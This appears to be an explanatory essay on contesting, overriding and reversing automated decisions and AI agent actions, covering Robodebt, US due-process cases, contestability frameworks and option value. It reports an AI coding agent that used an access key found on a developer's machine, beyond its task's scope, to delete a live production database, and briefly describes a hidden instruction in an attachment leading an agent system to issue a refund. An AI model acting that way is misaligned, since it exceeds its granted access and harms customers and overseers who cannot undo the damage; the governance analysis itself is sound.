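# Contestability and Reversibility in the Governance of Automated Decisions and AI Agents

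## What it means to contest, override or reverse an automated action

Contestability is the ability of an affected person to dispute an automated decision or action before someone with the power to change it. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an action's effects or compensate for them, which depends on who attempts the repair, what it requires and how long it remains possible. Both matter wherever organisations let software make decisions or take actions that affect people, as when a benefits agency's computer cuts a payment, a platform's filter removes a post, or an AI agent moves money and deletes files. Either can exist without the other. A person may win a challenge after the damage has become impossible to repair, or may have no way to request a repair that an engineer could make with one command.

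### A debt notice and a deleted database

A casual worker stays on one employer's payroll all year. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 26 weeks, then gets no shifts for the other 26, when she claims unemployment benefit and truthfully declares no earnings. Years later, the benefits agency's computer finds a mismatch between her declarations and the yearly total of $26,000 that her employer reported to the tax office. It sends a letter to an old address asking her to enter her earnings for each fortnight. When she doesn't reply, the system divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns her $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. It calculates that she was overpaid, issues a debt notice and adds a ten per cent recovery fee. She learns of the debt when the agency takes her tax refund to repay it. She finds her payslips and asks for a review, and an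 officer cancels the debt and returns the money. The worker and her figures are invented, but the data match, averaging and fee follow a real Australian system. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes that system.

The other case involves an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Each request an agent makes to a piece of software is called a tool call. A small firm sells booking software to car-rental businesses and keeps their bookings in a database at a cloud host. One of its developers asks an agent to fix a fault in a test copy of the product. The agent meets an error it cannot get past, searches the developer's machine and finds an access key that happens to work for the firm's whole account. As a step towards the repair,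 it makes a single tool call to delete a storage volume, which holds the live database. The host's software accepts the key as valid and deletes the volume at once, although a customer who orders the same deletion through the host's website has 48 hours to cancel it. The developer sees what has happened and stops the agent. Staff at the rental counters cannot look up who has booked which car. Eventually the host's engineers find an offsite copy and restore the database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the incident behind this example, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains how it happened from the perspective of Railway, the host.

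### What each power repairs

Six different responses to a machine's mistake are possible in these stories, and ordinary speech calls most of them "fixing it".

| Response | Who holds the power | When it works | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contestation**: disputing the decision or action before someone able to change it | The affected person starts it; a reviewer decides | Once the person knows, and while the reviewer can still change something | Everything, until the reviewer's remedy takes effect |
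| **Override**: replacing or disregarding the system's output | The person operating or supervising the system | Mainly before the output takes effect | Effects already under way, and similar cases nobody looked at |
| **Interruption**: stopping the system while it is acting | Anyone with a working stop control | Only while the system is running | Every completed action |
| **Restoration**: returning the affected state to what it was | Whoever has a record of that state and the authority to write it back | While the record survives | What people did, lost or learned in between |
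| **Compensation**: a further action or payment that makes up for an effect | Whoever has the money or means | Often long afterwards | The earlier state, which does not return |
| **Recourse**: changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time | The affected person, if the circumstances are hers to change | Before the next decision | The present decision, which stands |

The term "recourse" needs the most care because in legal English it often means a remedy. In the sense used here, an adviser offers recourse by telling the worker to keep her address current and save every payslip, which may spare her the next notice. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain that recourse takes the decision to be valid, while contestability presumes that it may be wrong. Offering only recourse to someone with a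 false debt therefore amounts to telling her to adapt to the mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call recourse cooperative and contestation adversarial, since an institution may prefer that nobody find its error.

Override and contestation can both end with a human judgement replacing the machine's, but different people start them. An officer who looks at the averaged figures and discards them before the notice goes out has overridden the system. The worker cannot discard the figures herself, so she contests them by asking someone else to do it. Override also requires a pause in which someone can intervene. The developer had full authority to refuse the deletion but could not use it because the agent never stopped for approval.

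An off switch can only interrupt an automated action. Stopping the agent did not restore the volume, but it was still worth doing because, as Abdelwahab remarks, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair it. The equivalent in the debt case is a freeze on collection during a review, which protects the worker's next tax refund but does not recover the last one. SBS's *Senate committee investigates Centrelink debt recovery* reports this change at Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency.

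Restoring what an agent has changed is seldom simple. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist. Second, the person or agent undoing the change must have enough access to put the old data back alone, with no need to ask anyone for help. Third, the change must not have reached anyone outside the system, because restoring the data can't make them forget what they read or reverse what they did in response. The deleted database meets only the first requirement, and only if the offsite copy is complete. The firm cannot load that copy itself, and some customers have already walked away from the rental counters.

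Restoring a backup can also cause new harm. Suppose the firm had set up an empty replacement database and counter staff had spent the day entering new bookings into it. Overwriting it with the old copy would recover yesterday's bookings but erase today's. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the survival of later, legitimate work as a separate check from the removal of the mistake.

When the earlier state cannot be restored, it may still be possible to compensate for the action. *Task-State Governance*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate ordinary software screens, gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, which leaves the recipient with two messages instead of none. On its rollback screen, the system described in the paper clearly marks actions that nothing can offset, such as a completed financial settlement, so that users do not believe they can undo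 everything.

Reversibility includes both restoration and compensation, and it comes in degrees. Waghmare and Sufi grade tool calls on a five-level scale: R0 for no effect, R1 for restorable, R2 for compensable at a bounded and knowable cost, R3 for cases where recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort, and R4 for irreversible. The same operation can fall into different grades. A deletion made through the host's website had a 48-hour undo window, during which someone could still reverse it, but the same deletion ordered by a program had no undo window that the customer could use.

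### When a decision becomes an action

The debt began as a decision, in the form of a record stating that a person owes a sum. Someone with access can amend the record in a minute, and if nobody has relied on it yet, the amendment fixes nearly everything. The hard questions about decisions include what evidence shows that the record is wrong, who has the authority to change it, and how much a human was involved in making it. Several legal rights apply only to solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement.

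The deletion was an action that changed the world. Nobody sent the car-rental businesses a ruling, gave them reasons or told them where to send an objection. They cannot point to a wrong entry about themselves, and recourse means little for them because their own conduct didn't produce the result. They need the bookings to exist again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's epistemic state (the context, beliefs and information it has gathered) and the world state (the changes its actions have caused outside). The two roll back differently, so a developer could erase every trace of the deletion from the agent's memory without restoring the volume.

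Collecting a mistaken debt turns an error in the records into harm outside them, and each step puts more of the repair beyond the reviewer's reach. While the debt is only an entry in the agency's files, cancelling it is enough. After the agency takes the worker's tax refund, someone must also return the money. If a debt collector has the file, a second organisation must correct its records. If she has missed her rent because the refund did not arrive, no officer at the agency can reverse what her landlord does next. A mistaken action can also introduce new errors into records. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which defines agentic AI by its power to change the state of other systems, points out that errors then spread into records, workflows and later decisions. For example, losing a payment record can make a customer who has paid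 look like a debtor.

Older systems left at least some time between a decision and the resulting action, during which a person could appeal. Agents can remove that interval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical revenue department where one agent reads a citizen's grievance, another drafts the response, and a third updates the record, pays a refund and sends the notice. An attachment contains a hidden instruction to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. By the time a person reads the notice, the system has already made the decision and paid the refund.

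### Four conditions of a working challenge

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how contributors to an Australian consultation saw the steps of a challenge, from learning that a decision exists to receiving a new one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for an accessible channel, an impartial review and effective remedies. We can combine these accounts and extend them to actions to get four conditions, all of which must hold for the same action.

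1. **The person knows of the action.** The worker did not, because the letter went astray. A rental clerk sees an empty screen and has no reason to suspect an agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that an affected outsider without notice and some identifier for the action cannot even locate the process to contest.

2. **She has standing to object.** Standing here means, more broadly than in court, that somebody will accept the complaint as hers to make. The worker has it, since the notice bears her name. A traveller whose booking vanished dealt with the rental business, which dealt with the software firm, which dealt with the host. The person who gave the agent its permissions and the person who needs the remedy may never have heard of each other.

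3. **She reaches a reviewer with power to change it.** A helpline operator who can explain the debt but not alter it does not count. Power may also sit apart from responsibility: in the database case the firm owes its customers an answer, while only the host can load the backup.

4. **A remedy is still possible.** Somebody whom the reviewer can direct must be able to restore or compensate for the effect, at a cost they will bear, before the chance lapses.

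The last condition is reversibility, which is whether the action can still be undone when the reviewer rules. It is independent of the others, since knowledge, standing and a competent reviewer determine only whether someone can challenge an action. The software firm might know exactly what happened, have an unquestioned claim, and reach the host's most senior engineer within a minute. If no copy of the data exists, the engineer can agree completely and still restore nothing. Any remedy must then be compensation, which may fall far short for a business that has lost its only records.

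A ruling can be worthwhile even when the action cannot be reversed, because it can clear a person's name or expose a faulty system before it affects someone else. A Monash University working group quoted by Lyons and colleagues values contestability because a failing system might otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. Irreversible actions therefore still deserve a hearing, although the benefit then goes largely to people other than the one who contested the action. Reversibility is also insufficient on its own, since a backup that only the host can load is no use to a customer whose complaint the host will not hear.

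The conditions also draw on the same limited time. Learning of an action, lodging an objection and waiting for a ruling each take days or weeks, while the undo window starts with the action itself. If the three delays together exceed the window, the challenge comes too late to reverse anything, even if the hearing is fair. Organisations can shorten the delays or lengthen the window. Lengthening the window has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. For the price of two days of storage, the host keeps the chance to discover that the customer never meant to delete anything.

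### What each kind of evidence can establish

Philosophical arguments can establish why the power to challenge a decision is worth having and what would justify overturning one, and statutes and judgments establish what a person may demand. Neither shows whether people manage to use that power or get what they demand. Public inquiries provide more evidence of practice, often from internal documents, but governments tend to set them up after something has gone badly wrong, so they are poor evidence about ordinary cases. Appeal statistics cover ordinary cases, but only those that someone disputed. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), patterns of contestation vary with people's motivations, capacities and access to resources, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence of a low number of errors. A high success rate is also ambiguous, because people with strong cases may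 be the most likely to appeal.

Experiments can isolate how an appeal route or an override button affects people's behaviour, but their participants rarely risk losing a home or an income, so the results are limited evidence about people who do. Software tests are narrower in scope but can show with more certainty whether a given undo procedure restores a given state under known conditions. Waghmare and Sufi run such tests on synthetic files and exclude outside observers by design, so their results don't show how often recovery works in real deployments. Activity logs and incident reports do come from real deployments, but companies hold most of them and choose what to publish, so the absence of a public record is weak evidence either way. Shi and DiFranzo limit their audit of public documents to what is visible because a control that no document mentions may still exist.

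## Why people should be able to challenge automated decisions, and what can overturn one

Before software made many decisions about public benefits, American courts had to decide when people could challenge the loss of one. The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and the courts had to settle whether that process must come before the loss or could come after it. In the 1970s, judges gave different answers for two kinds of benefit, largely because they thought paying the missed benefits later would repair more of the harm for one kind than for the other.

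### A hearing before the loss or after it

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City welfare recipients whose aid had been cut off, or was about to be, without prior notice or a hearing. One recipient, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he maintained that he didn't use drugs. After the recipients sued, the city began to send a letter giving its reasons and allowed seven days to request a review by a higher official. Recipients could argue their case in writing but could not appear in person or question the witnesses against them. If they later won at a full hearing, they would receive everything the city had wrongly withheld.

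The Court found that this came too late. An eligible person with no other income loses "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the search for food and rent leaves him less able to fight the decision. So the hearing had to come before the aid stopped. The recipient must get timely notice of the reasons and be allowed to speak to the decision maker in person, confront adverse witnesses, and bring a lawyer if he can find one. An impartial official who took no part in the original decision must base the ruling on the evidence presented and give reasons.

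The Court accepted that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Wrongly continuing payments could therefore cause a permanent loss, as could wrongly stopping them, but the Court thought the recipient's loss was more serious. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 when, in 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended. He replied that the agency had misdescribed his back condition and already had enough evidence that he was disabled. The agency stood by its view, and his payments ended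 that summer. He went to court without asking the agency to reconsider.

The majority set out a balancing test. To decide what procedure a person is due, a court weighs:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much extra safeguards would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that extra safeguards would require.

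We can read this as a rough calculation in which an earlier hearing is worth requiring if the total harm from the wrongful cuts it would prevent is greater than the cost of the hearings. The Court put no figures on these quantities, and it said the final choice involves more than weighing expenses against interests case by case.

The harm of wrongly stopping a benefit depends on what a later ruling can repair. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a benefit of $500 a month and repays the $6,000 a year later. A recipient with savings has lost little beyond the use of the money, but one who was evicted in the third month doesn't get her home back. A hearing before the benefit stops can prevent losses that repayment can't undo. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a constitutional claim to a hearing before the loss rests on the proposition that a later hearing cannot give full relief.

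Welfare and disability recipients could both receive back pay if they won, so the two rulings differ over what happens to people while they wait. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the majority reasoned that recipients might have savings, family earnings or other public help. It also thought that disability decisions, which relied on written medical reports, were less prone to error than welfare decisions, which often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. Yet the wait for a hearing and decision exceeded a year. The opinion cites government figures for 1965 showing that the median family of a disabled worker held $940 in liquid assets, about four months of the median family income.

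Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not have reversed any of that. The majority reasoned that due process rules depend on the risk of error in typical cases, not rare exceptions. That is understandable for a programme with about 3.7 million recipients, but it means that the people with the least savings bear the irreversible losses.

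The parties also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Claimants' supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 per cent, which covered only people who appealed again after the agency had reconsidered their cases and refused them. The government divided the reversals at that later stage by all terminations and got 3.3 per cent. Including the reversals on reconsideration raised the figure to 12.2 per cent. The majority considered these numbers relevant but not decisive because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, and 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases included a fresh medical examination. A reversal could therefore reflect new evidence rather than a mistake by the first official.

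Under the balancing test, a hearing matters mainly because it prevents mistakes, but there are other reasons to want one. The opinion in *Goldberg* connects uninterrupted welfare with the dignity of the people who depend on it. Huang and Grote base their case on agency. They argue that a person loses some control over her life when an opaque model decides her prospects, and regains part of it when she has information she can use to challenge the decision. On this view, she has a claim to be heard even if the institution is usually right.

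### When software sets the rule and applies it

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automation disrupts these protections by merging rulemaking with decisions about individuals, which American administrative law keeps separate. The public can take part when an agency makes a rule, and a person gets notice and a chance to be heard when the agency applies it to her. A programmer who turns a benefits rule into code is both making and applying a rule, because the code inevitably departs from the written rule in places and then decides every later case. The public has no say in those changes, and a hearing officer, who tends to presume that the computer is right, sees only how they affect one case.

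Citron also doubted that the *Mathews* test could handle the cost of investigating automated systems. If experts charged $300,000 to work out how a system calculates entitlements, and a typical error cost a claimant $1,500, no single hearing would justify the expense. But if the same fault affected 1,000 people, the errors would total $1.5 million, which would justify the investigation. A court that weighs one claim at a time never considers that total. Citron therefore proposed that officials do more of the investigating, through quality control that would partly replace the contest between claimant and agency. That requires records, which some early government systems did not keep. An essay carried by The Living Library notes that without an audit trail, nobody could review the law and facts behind those systems' decisions.

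In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) responded to American proposals that relied mainly on checking whole systems in advance, arguing that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. They sorted the possible forms of this right into four archetypes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains along two axes. A contestation rule fixes the details beforehand, such as who must give notice and how long each side has, while a contestation standard establishes the right and leaves those details to later decision makers. Either can be procedural, covering only how to object, or substantive, also specifying grounds on which an objection can succeed. The table applies the four archetypes to an imaginary law on loan refusals.

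| | **Procedural** | **Substantive** |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The bank must give notice within 7 days, accept objections for 30 days and reply within 14. | The same timetable applies, and the bank must withdraw any refusal that rests on false data. |
| **Standard** | An applicant may contest a refusal. | An applicant may contest a refusal as inaccurate or discriminatory. |

The choice between a procedural and a substantive standard affects who has the advantage in a dispute. Under a procedural standard, the bank can design the process and then decide what counts as a good objection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is close to this type because it grants a right to contest a decision but gives little detail on how to do so. A substantive standard gives the applicant something definite to prove, but it can miss errors that its drafters didn't foresee.

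A legal right also needs a system that can respond to it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and drew from it five features that make a system contestable:

- **Built-in safeguards** limit what the system can do by itself. For example, a second system outside the organisation could check each decision and send disagreements to a person.
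- **Interactive control** lets staff correct or override an output, or add context that the system lacks.
- **Explanations** tell the affected person that a decision exists, how she can contest it, how the system reached it and why the organisation considers it justified.
- **Human review on request** puts her in dialogue with someone who has the authority and ability to change the decision.
- **Tools for scrutiny** give outsiders documents and performance figures for judging the system as a whole.

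Six development practices accompany these features. Before building a system, developers assess its likely harms and make contestability a condition of accepting the finished system. They bring affected people into disputes over what to measure and how to model it, which Alfrink and colleagues call an agonistic approach because it expects conflict and makes room for it. They test the system with those people during development, monitor it after launch for unfair results, train its users in its limits, and give outside bodies continuing oversight. Alfrink and colleagues present this as a preliminary framework for others to test. They drew it from researchers' recommendations, so it is not evidence that systems with these features correct more mistakes.

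### Whether individual appeals can fix a faulty system

The main objection to a right of appeal is that it makes vulnerable people correct errors while the faulty system keeps running. A footnote in *Goldberg* quotes an earlier observation that pursuing an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that few dependent people have. According to *Adaptable Due Process*, appealing became harder after the 1996 American welfare law. Work requirements meant that more recipients had jobs, which they could put at risk by attending a hearing, and cuts to legal services made it harder to find a lawyer.

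Even a successful challenge usually changes only the challenger's own case. Court remedies generally address a decision's impact on specific individuals rather than on groups, according to a Verfassungsblog article. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme behind the averaged debts, people won appeals while the averaging continued.

Defenders of appeals reply that appeals can reveal a fault as well as correct a decision. Suppose an error affects 10,000 people and 2 per cent of them appeal. If they all win, 200 decisions are corrected and 9,800 stay wrong. But 200 complaints about the same calculation are good reason to examine it. Alfrink and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations use appeals in their monitoring, and they report proposals to publish cases so that people can find others in the same position. Groups could then object together, and a representative could act for someone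 who cannot manage an appeal alone.

Audits and appeals also find different problems. An auditor with access to thousands of records can notice that a model refuses one group more often, which no member of the group could see from her own refusal letter. But she may have a payslip that shows her record is wrong, which an auditor working from that record would miss. This is a good reason to combine individual rights with oversight of the whole system, as Kaminski and Urban propose. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, go further and look for ways the public, not only the person affected, could contest how institutions use AI.

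The reply is convincing about detecting faults, but appeals lead to repairs only if somebody compares them, has the authority to stop the faulty process, and reopens the cases of people who never complained. An organisation that settles each dispute separately can lose every appeal without learning what is wrong with the process.

### When a decision is wrong by the institution's own standard

A reviewer who hears an appeal also needs a reason to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues look for such reasons in the decision maker's own aims. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not, and let a decision of 1 mean approval. The normatively correct decision is then *y*, where "normatively correct" means correct by the principle the bank has adopted, whether or not that principle is morally sound.

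The bank cannot observe *y* in advance, so it relies on features *x*, such as income and credit history. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that a person with those features will repay, and let τ be the threshold that the bank requires. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the features warrant:

*d(x)* = 1 if *p(x)* > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The bank does not know the true probability either. It has a model that produces an estimate, *q*, and a file, *x′*, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is:

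*a(x′)* = 1 if *q(x′)* > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is **normatively contestable** if *a(x′)* ≠ *y*, meaning the bank misjudged what the applicant would do. It is **epistemically contestable** if *a(x′)* ≠ *d(x)*, meaning the bank misjudged what her features warrant.

Many decisions can be epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Suppose the bank sets τ at 0.80, and 740 of 1,000 applicants with identical features would repay. Since 0.74 is below the threshold, the bank refuses all 1,000. Every refusal is epistemically correct, yet 740 of them are normatively wrong. An applicant could object that the threshold is unreasonable, but Freiesleben and colleagues consider only what she can prove while accepting the bank's aims and tolerance for risk.

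### Why explanations find errors only nearby

Researchers have long hoped that explanations of a model's output would supply this proof. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common explanation methods, each of which becomes useful when its explanation conflicts with a rule of thumb people trust.

- A **counterfactual explanation** describes a similar applicant who would have received the other decision. It can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same result.
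- **LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) tries out many small variations on an applicant's features and fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores. The formula shows whether each feature raises or lowers the score in her vicinity. It can conflict with the intuition that, say, a higher income should never hurt.
- An **anchor** is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision to people like her. It can conflict with the intuition that some other fact about them is reason enough for the opposite decision.

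Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions, on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit cases. It refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. This conflicts with common sense, because asking for 38 more is unlikely to turn a bad risk into a good one. LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, confirmed that a larger loan raised the score for cases close to this one.

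Something is wrong with that model, but the conflict doesn't show which decision is mistaken. The bank could answer that it should have refused both requests. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" if an epistemically wrong decision exists within a small distance of the applicant's features. They call a model "somewhere inaccurate" if it estimates at least one probability wrongly within that distance. This is an even weaker finding, because a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold.

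They prove the point with an artificial case. Each person has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* at 0.5 and above, so it rises until *x* reaches 0.5 and then falls. The neighbourhood extends 0.1 in either direction.

A person with a true probability of 0.20 scores 0.40 and is refused a loan, while someone with a true probability of 0.26 scores 0.52 and gets one. The first person can fairly complain of inconsistency, but the refusal is right and the second person's loan is the mistake, because both true probabilities are well below 0.5.

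LIME fails differently at *x* = 0.60. It correctly shows that the model's score falls as *x* rises, but the true probability increases. At *x* = 0.55, for instance, the model estimates 0.90 when the true probability is 0.55. All the decisions within 0.1 of this person are still correct, because every score and every true probability in that range is above the threshold.

The example for the anchor is a person at 0.55. The model approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.74, but under a sound rule, anyone below 0.5 should be refused. The model and the rule conflict at 0.49, where the model wrongly approves. The person at 0.55 is above the threshold, so the model treated them correctly.

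In all three cases the human intuition was right. Intuitions can also be wrong, and then the conflict isn't evidence of a fault in the model. For example, applicants aged 17 and 18 may look nearly identical, but a bank has a legal reason to treat them differently. Explanations of this kind can therefore help a reviewer decide what to check, but they don't establish that the decision should change.

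### Three kinds of evidence against one refusal

The bank refuses another imaginary applicant because its model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.74, and the threshold is still 0.80. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal, each of which counts against a different part of the decision.

She could show that equally good models disagree. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but judge some individuals differently. The researchers' term for this disagreement is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank repeats its training procedure 100 times, and 62 of the resulting models refuse her while 38 approve. Only one answer can be epistemically correct. If it is refusal, 38 models are wrong about her, and if it is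 approval, 62 are. The probability that a randomly drawn model gets her case wrong is therefore at least the smaller share:

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38.

This figure describes the bank's procedure for producing models. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 38 per cent chance of being wrong. Agreement among the models wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, since 100 models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake. The bound also depends on her file being correct, and the argument fails if the bank has a good reason to trust its chosen model over the others. The 62 to 38 split doesn't show that the bank should lend, but it does show that an arbitrary choice may have decided her application. That is a strong reason for the bank to stop relying on the score and examine her case another way.

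She could instead show that the bank used wrong data. Say her file includes a missed payment that belongs to another person with the same name. Without that entry, the same model estimates 0.86, above the 0.80 threshold, and the refusal becomes an approval (*a(x′)* = 0 but *a(x)* = 1). Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right facts. A bank can hardly object to that assumption without casting doubt on all its other decisions. But she has to know what the file says and that the entry made a difference. If removing it raised the score only to 0.78, the error would not have changed the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that people be able to see the data used about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs, which they call what-if access.

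Finally, she could present overruling evidence, meaning a relevant fact that the model never considered. Suppose now that the file is accurate and 0.74 is the true probability of repayment for people with her features. She has just signed a permanent employment contract, but the model has no field for future jobs. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants who share her features hold such a contract, and 182 of them would repay, her probability of repayment is 182/200, or 0.91. That is above the bank's threshold, so the bank should now approve her, even though its original decision was correct for the features the model used.

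This argument rests on the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything relevant they know. Following this principle also reduces the bank's errors in the example. Refusing all 1,000 people produced 740 normatively wrong decisions. If the bank lends to the 200 with contracts, it makes 18 bad loans and still refuses 558 people who would have repaid, for a total of 576 errors.

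Freiesleben and colleagues offer a general proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of such errors when the probabilities are exact. If every error counts equally, that holds only when the threshold is one half. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.80 and it approves 1,000 people who repay at a rate of 0.82, of whom 180 default. Further evidence divides them into 500 people at 0.79 and 500 at 0.85. The bank now refuses the first group, 395 of whom would have repaid, and has 75 defaults in the second. Errors have risen from 180 to 470. But a threshold of 0.80 implies that one bad loan costs as much as four missed good ones, and with that weighting the total cost falls from 720 to 695. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but it can also lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid.

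Overruling evidence is hard to use in practice because the bank has no table giving the repayment rate of people with new contracts. The applicant has to argue that her new contract matters enough to change the decision, and negotiate with the bank. Even a successful argument doesn't prove that she will repay, since 18 of the 200 would not. But such an argument is usually the closest anyone can come to showing that a decision is normatively wrong, because the bank can observe *y* only if it makes the loan.

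### Whether an explanation can be enough

Huang and Grote also find that counterfactual explanations often fail people who want to contest a decision, but they see more use for these explanations, partly because they apply a different standard of proof. They distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough information to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. The German applicant who would have succeeded by asking for 38 more might well meet it, because the inconsistency suggests a serious possibility of error. This is compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs, which show only that she could not meet the overturn standard with that fact alone.

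In one of Huang and Grote's examples of discrimination, a hiring model rejects a man named Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An institution that reports only the smallest change would tell him about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, since it shows that his race made a difference when everything else stayed the same. In a case this direct, they think the explanation alone may be enough grounds to contest the decision.

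Their argument doesn't depend on the model being inaccurate. A model could predict Kenji's performance perfectly and still treat him unlawfully. Freiesleben and colleagues exclude such ethical grounds from their analysis, so their proofs don't apply to his case. Their broader conclusion, that explanations alone can't enable people to overturn decisions, is too strong if it covers direct discrimination.

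Most discrimination cases need more than one counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned away after personality tests. It was useful to learn that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he still had to connect the score to his condition and show that the condition had little bearing on the work. Another applicant with the same score and a worse employment record might not have been able to do so. Combinations of traits make this harder, because a model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man but not as a white woman or a man of another race. If a query can change or keep each of three traits, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten traits there are 1,023.

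An institution that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the law. This is similar to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want. Limits are necessary because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others, but limits also make an applicant more likely to miss the question that would have helped her.

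The two papers agree more closely on factual mistakes. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the applicant's debts or income incorrectly. A counterfactual might reveal this, but showing her the record and asking her to check it would be simpler and more reliable. Huang and Grote also imagine a vegan patient whom a hospital's model places at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis could be overruling evidence. He can see from the counterfactual about his diet why the diagnosis matters, but only if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

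The remaining disagreement is about how far the institution will cooperate. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the bank wants to correct its errors and will change a decision when someone proves it wrong, although they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Huang and Grote expect conflict from the start, but they too leave it to the applicant to find the error. That is hard for her because the bank holds the file and only the bank can train the alternative models. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden of proof on the operator instead. The bank would then have to show that its file was accurate and explain why its model deserved more trust than the 38 that would have approved her.

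## Why control depends on being able to stop and undo an action

A bank that wrongly refuses a loan still has the money, so it can make the loan if the applicant's challenge succeeds. But a payment, a deletion or an eviction may be impossible to reverse by the time a challenge succeeds. In the 1970s, economists studying forest preservation derived a formula for the value of keeping a decision reversible. The same formula later appeared in artificial intelligence research as an answer to when a machine would let a person switch it off.

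### The value of waiting to find out

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains option value with an example from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest now, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot reverse clear-cutting. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can use what they learn when they decide whether to log it. Claude Henry made a similar argument, also in 1974.

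The reasoning applies to any action that is hard to take back. Suppose a company's AI agent is ready to carry out a transaction that will gain 100 with probability 0.6 and lose 120 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

The average is positive, so a company that looked only at averages would go ahead. But suppose that waiting a day would reveal whether the transaction is good, although the delay would cut the gain to 90. The company would then act only if the news was good, and waiting is worth:

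0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54.

Waiting is better by 42. It avoids an expected loss of 48 and costs an expected 6 in reduced gains.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let *U* be the value of acting and 0 the value of doing nothing. Someone who learns *U* before choosing can take the better option in every case, which is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over all possibilities. Someone who must choose now can only take the option with the better average, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The first value is never smaller than the second. In the example they are 60 and 12, so learning *U* before choosing is worth 48, before subtracting the losses from delay.

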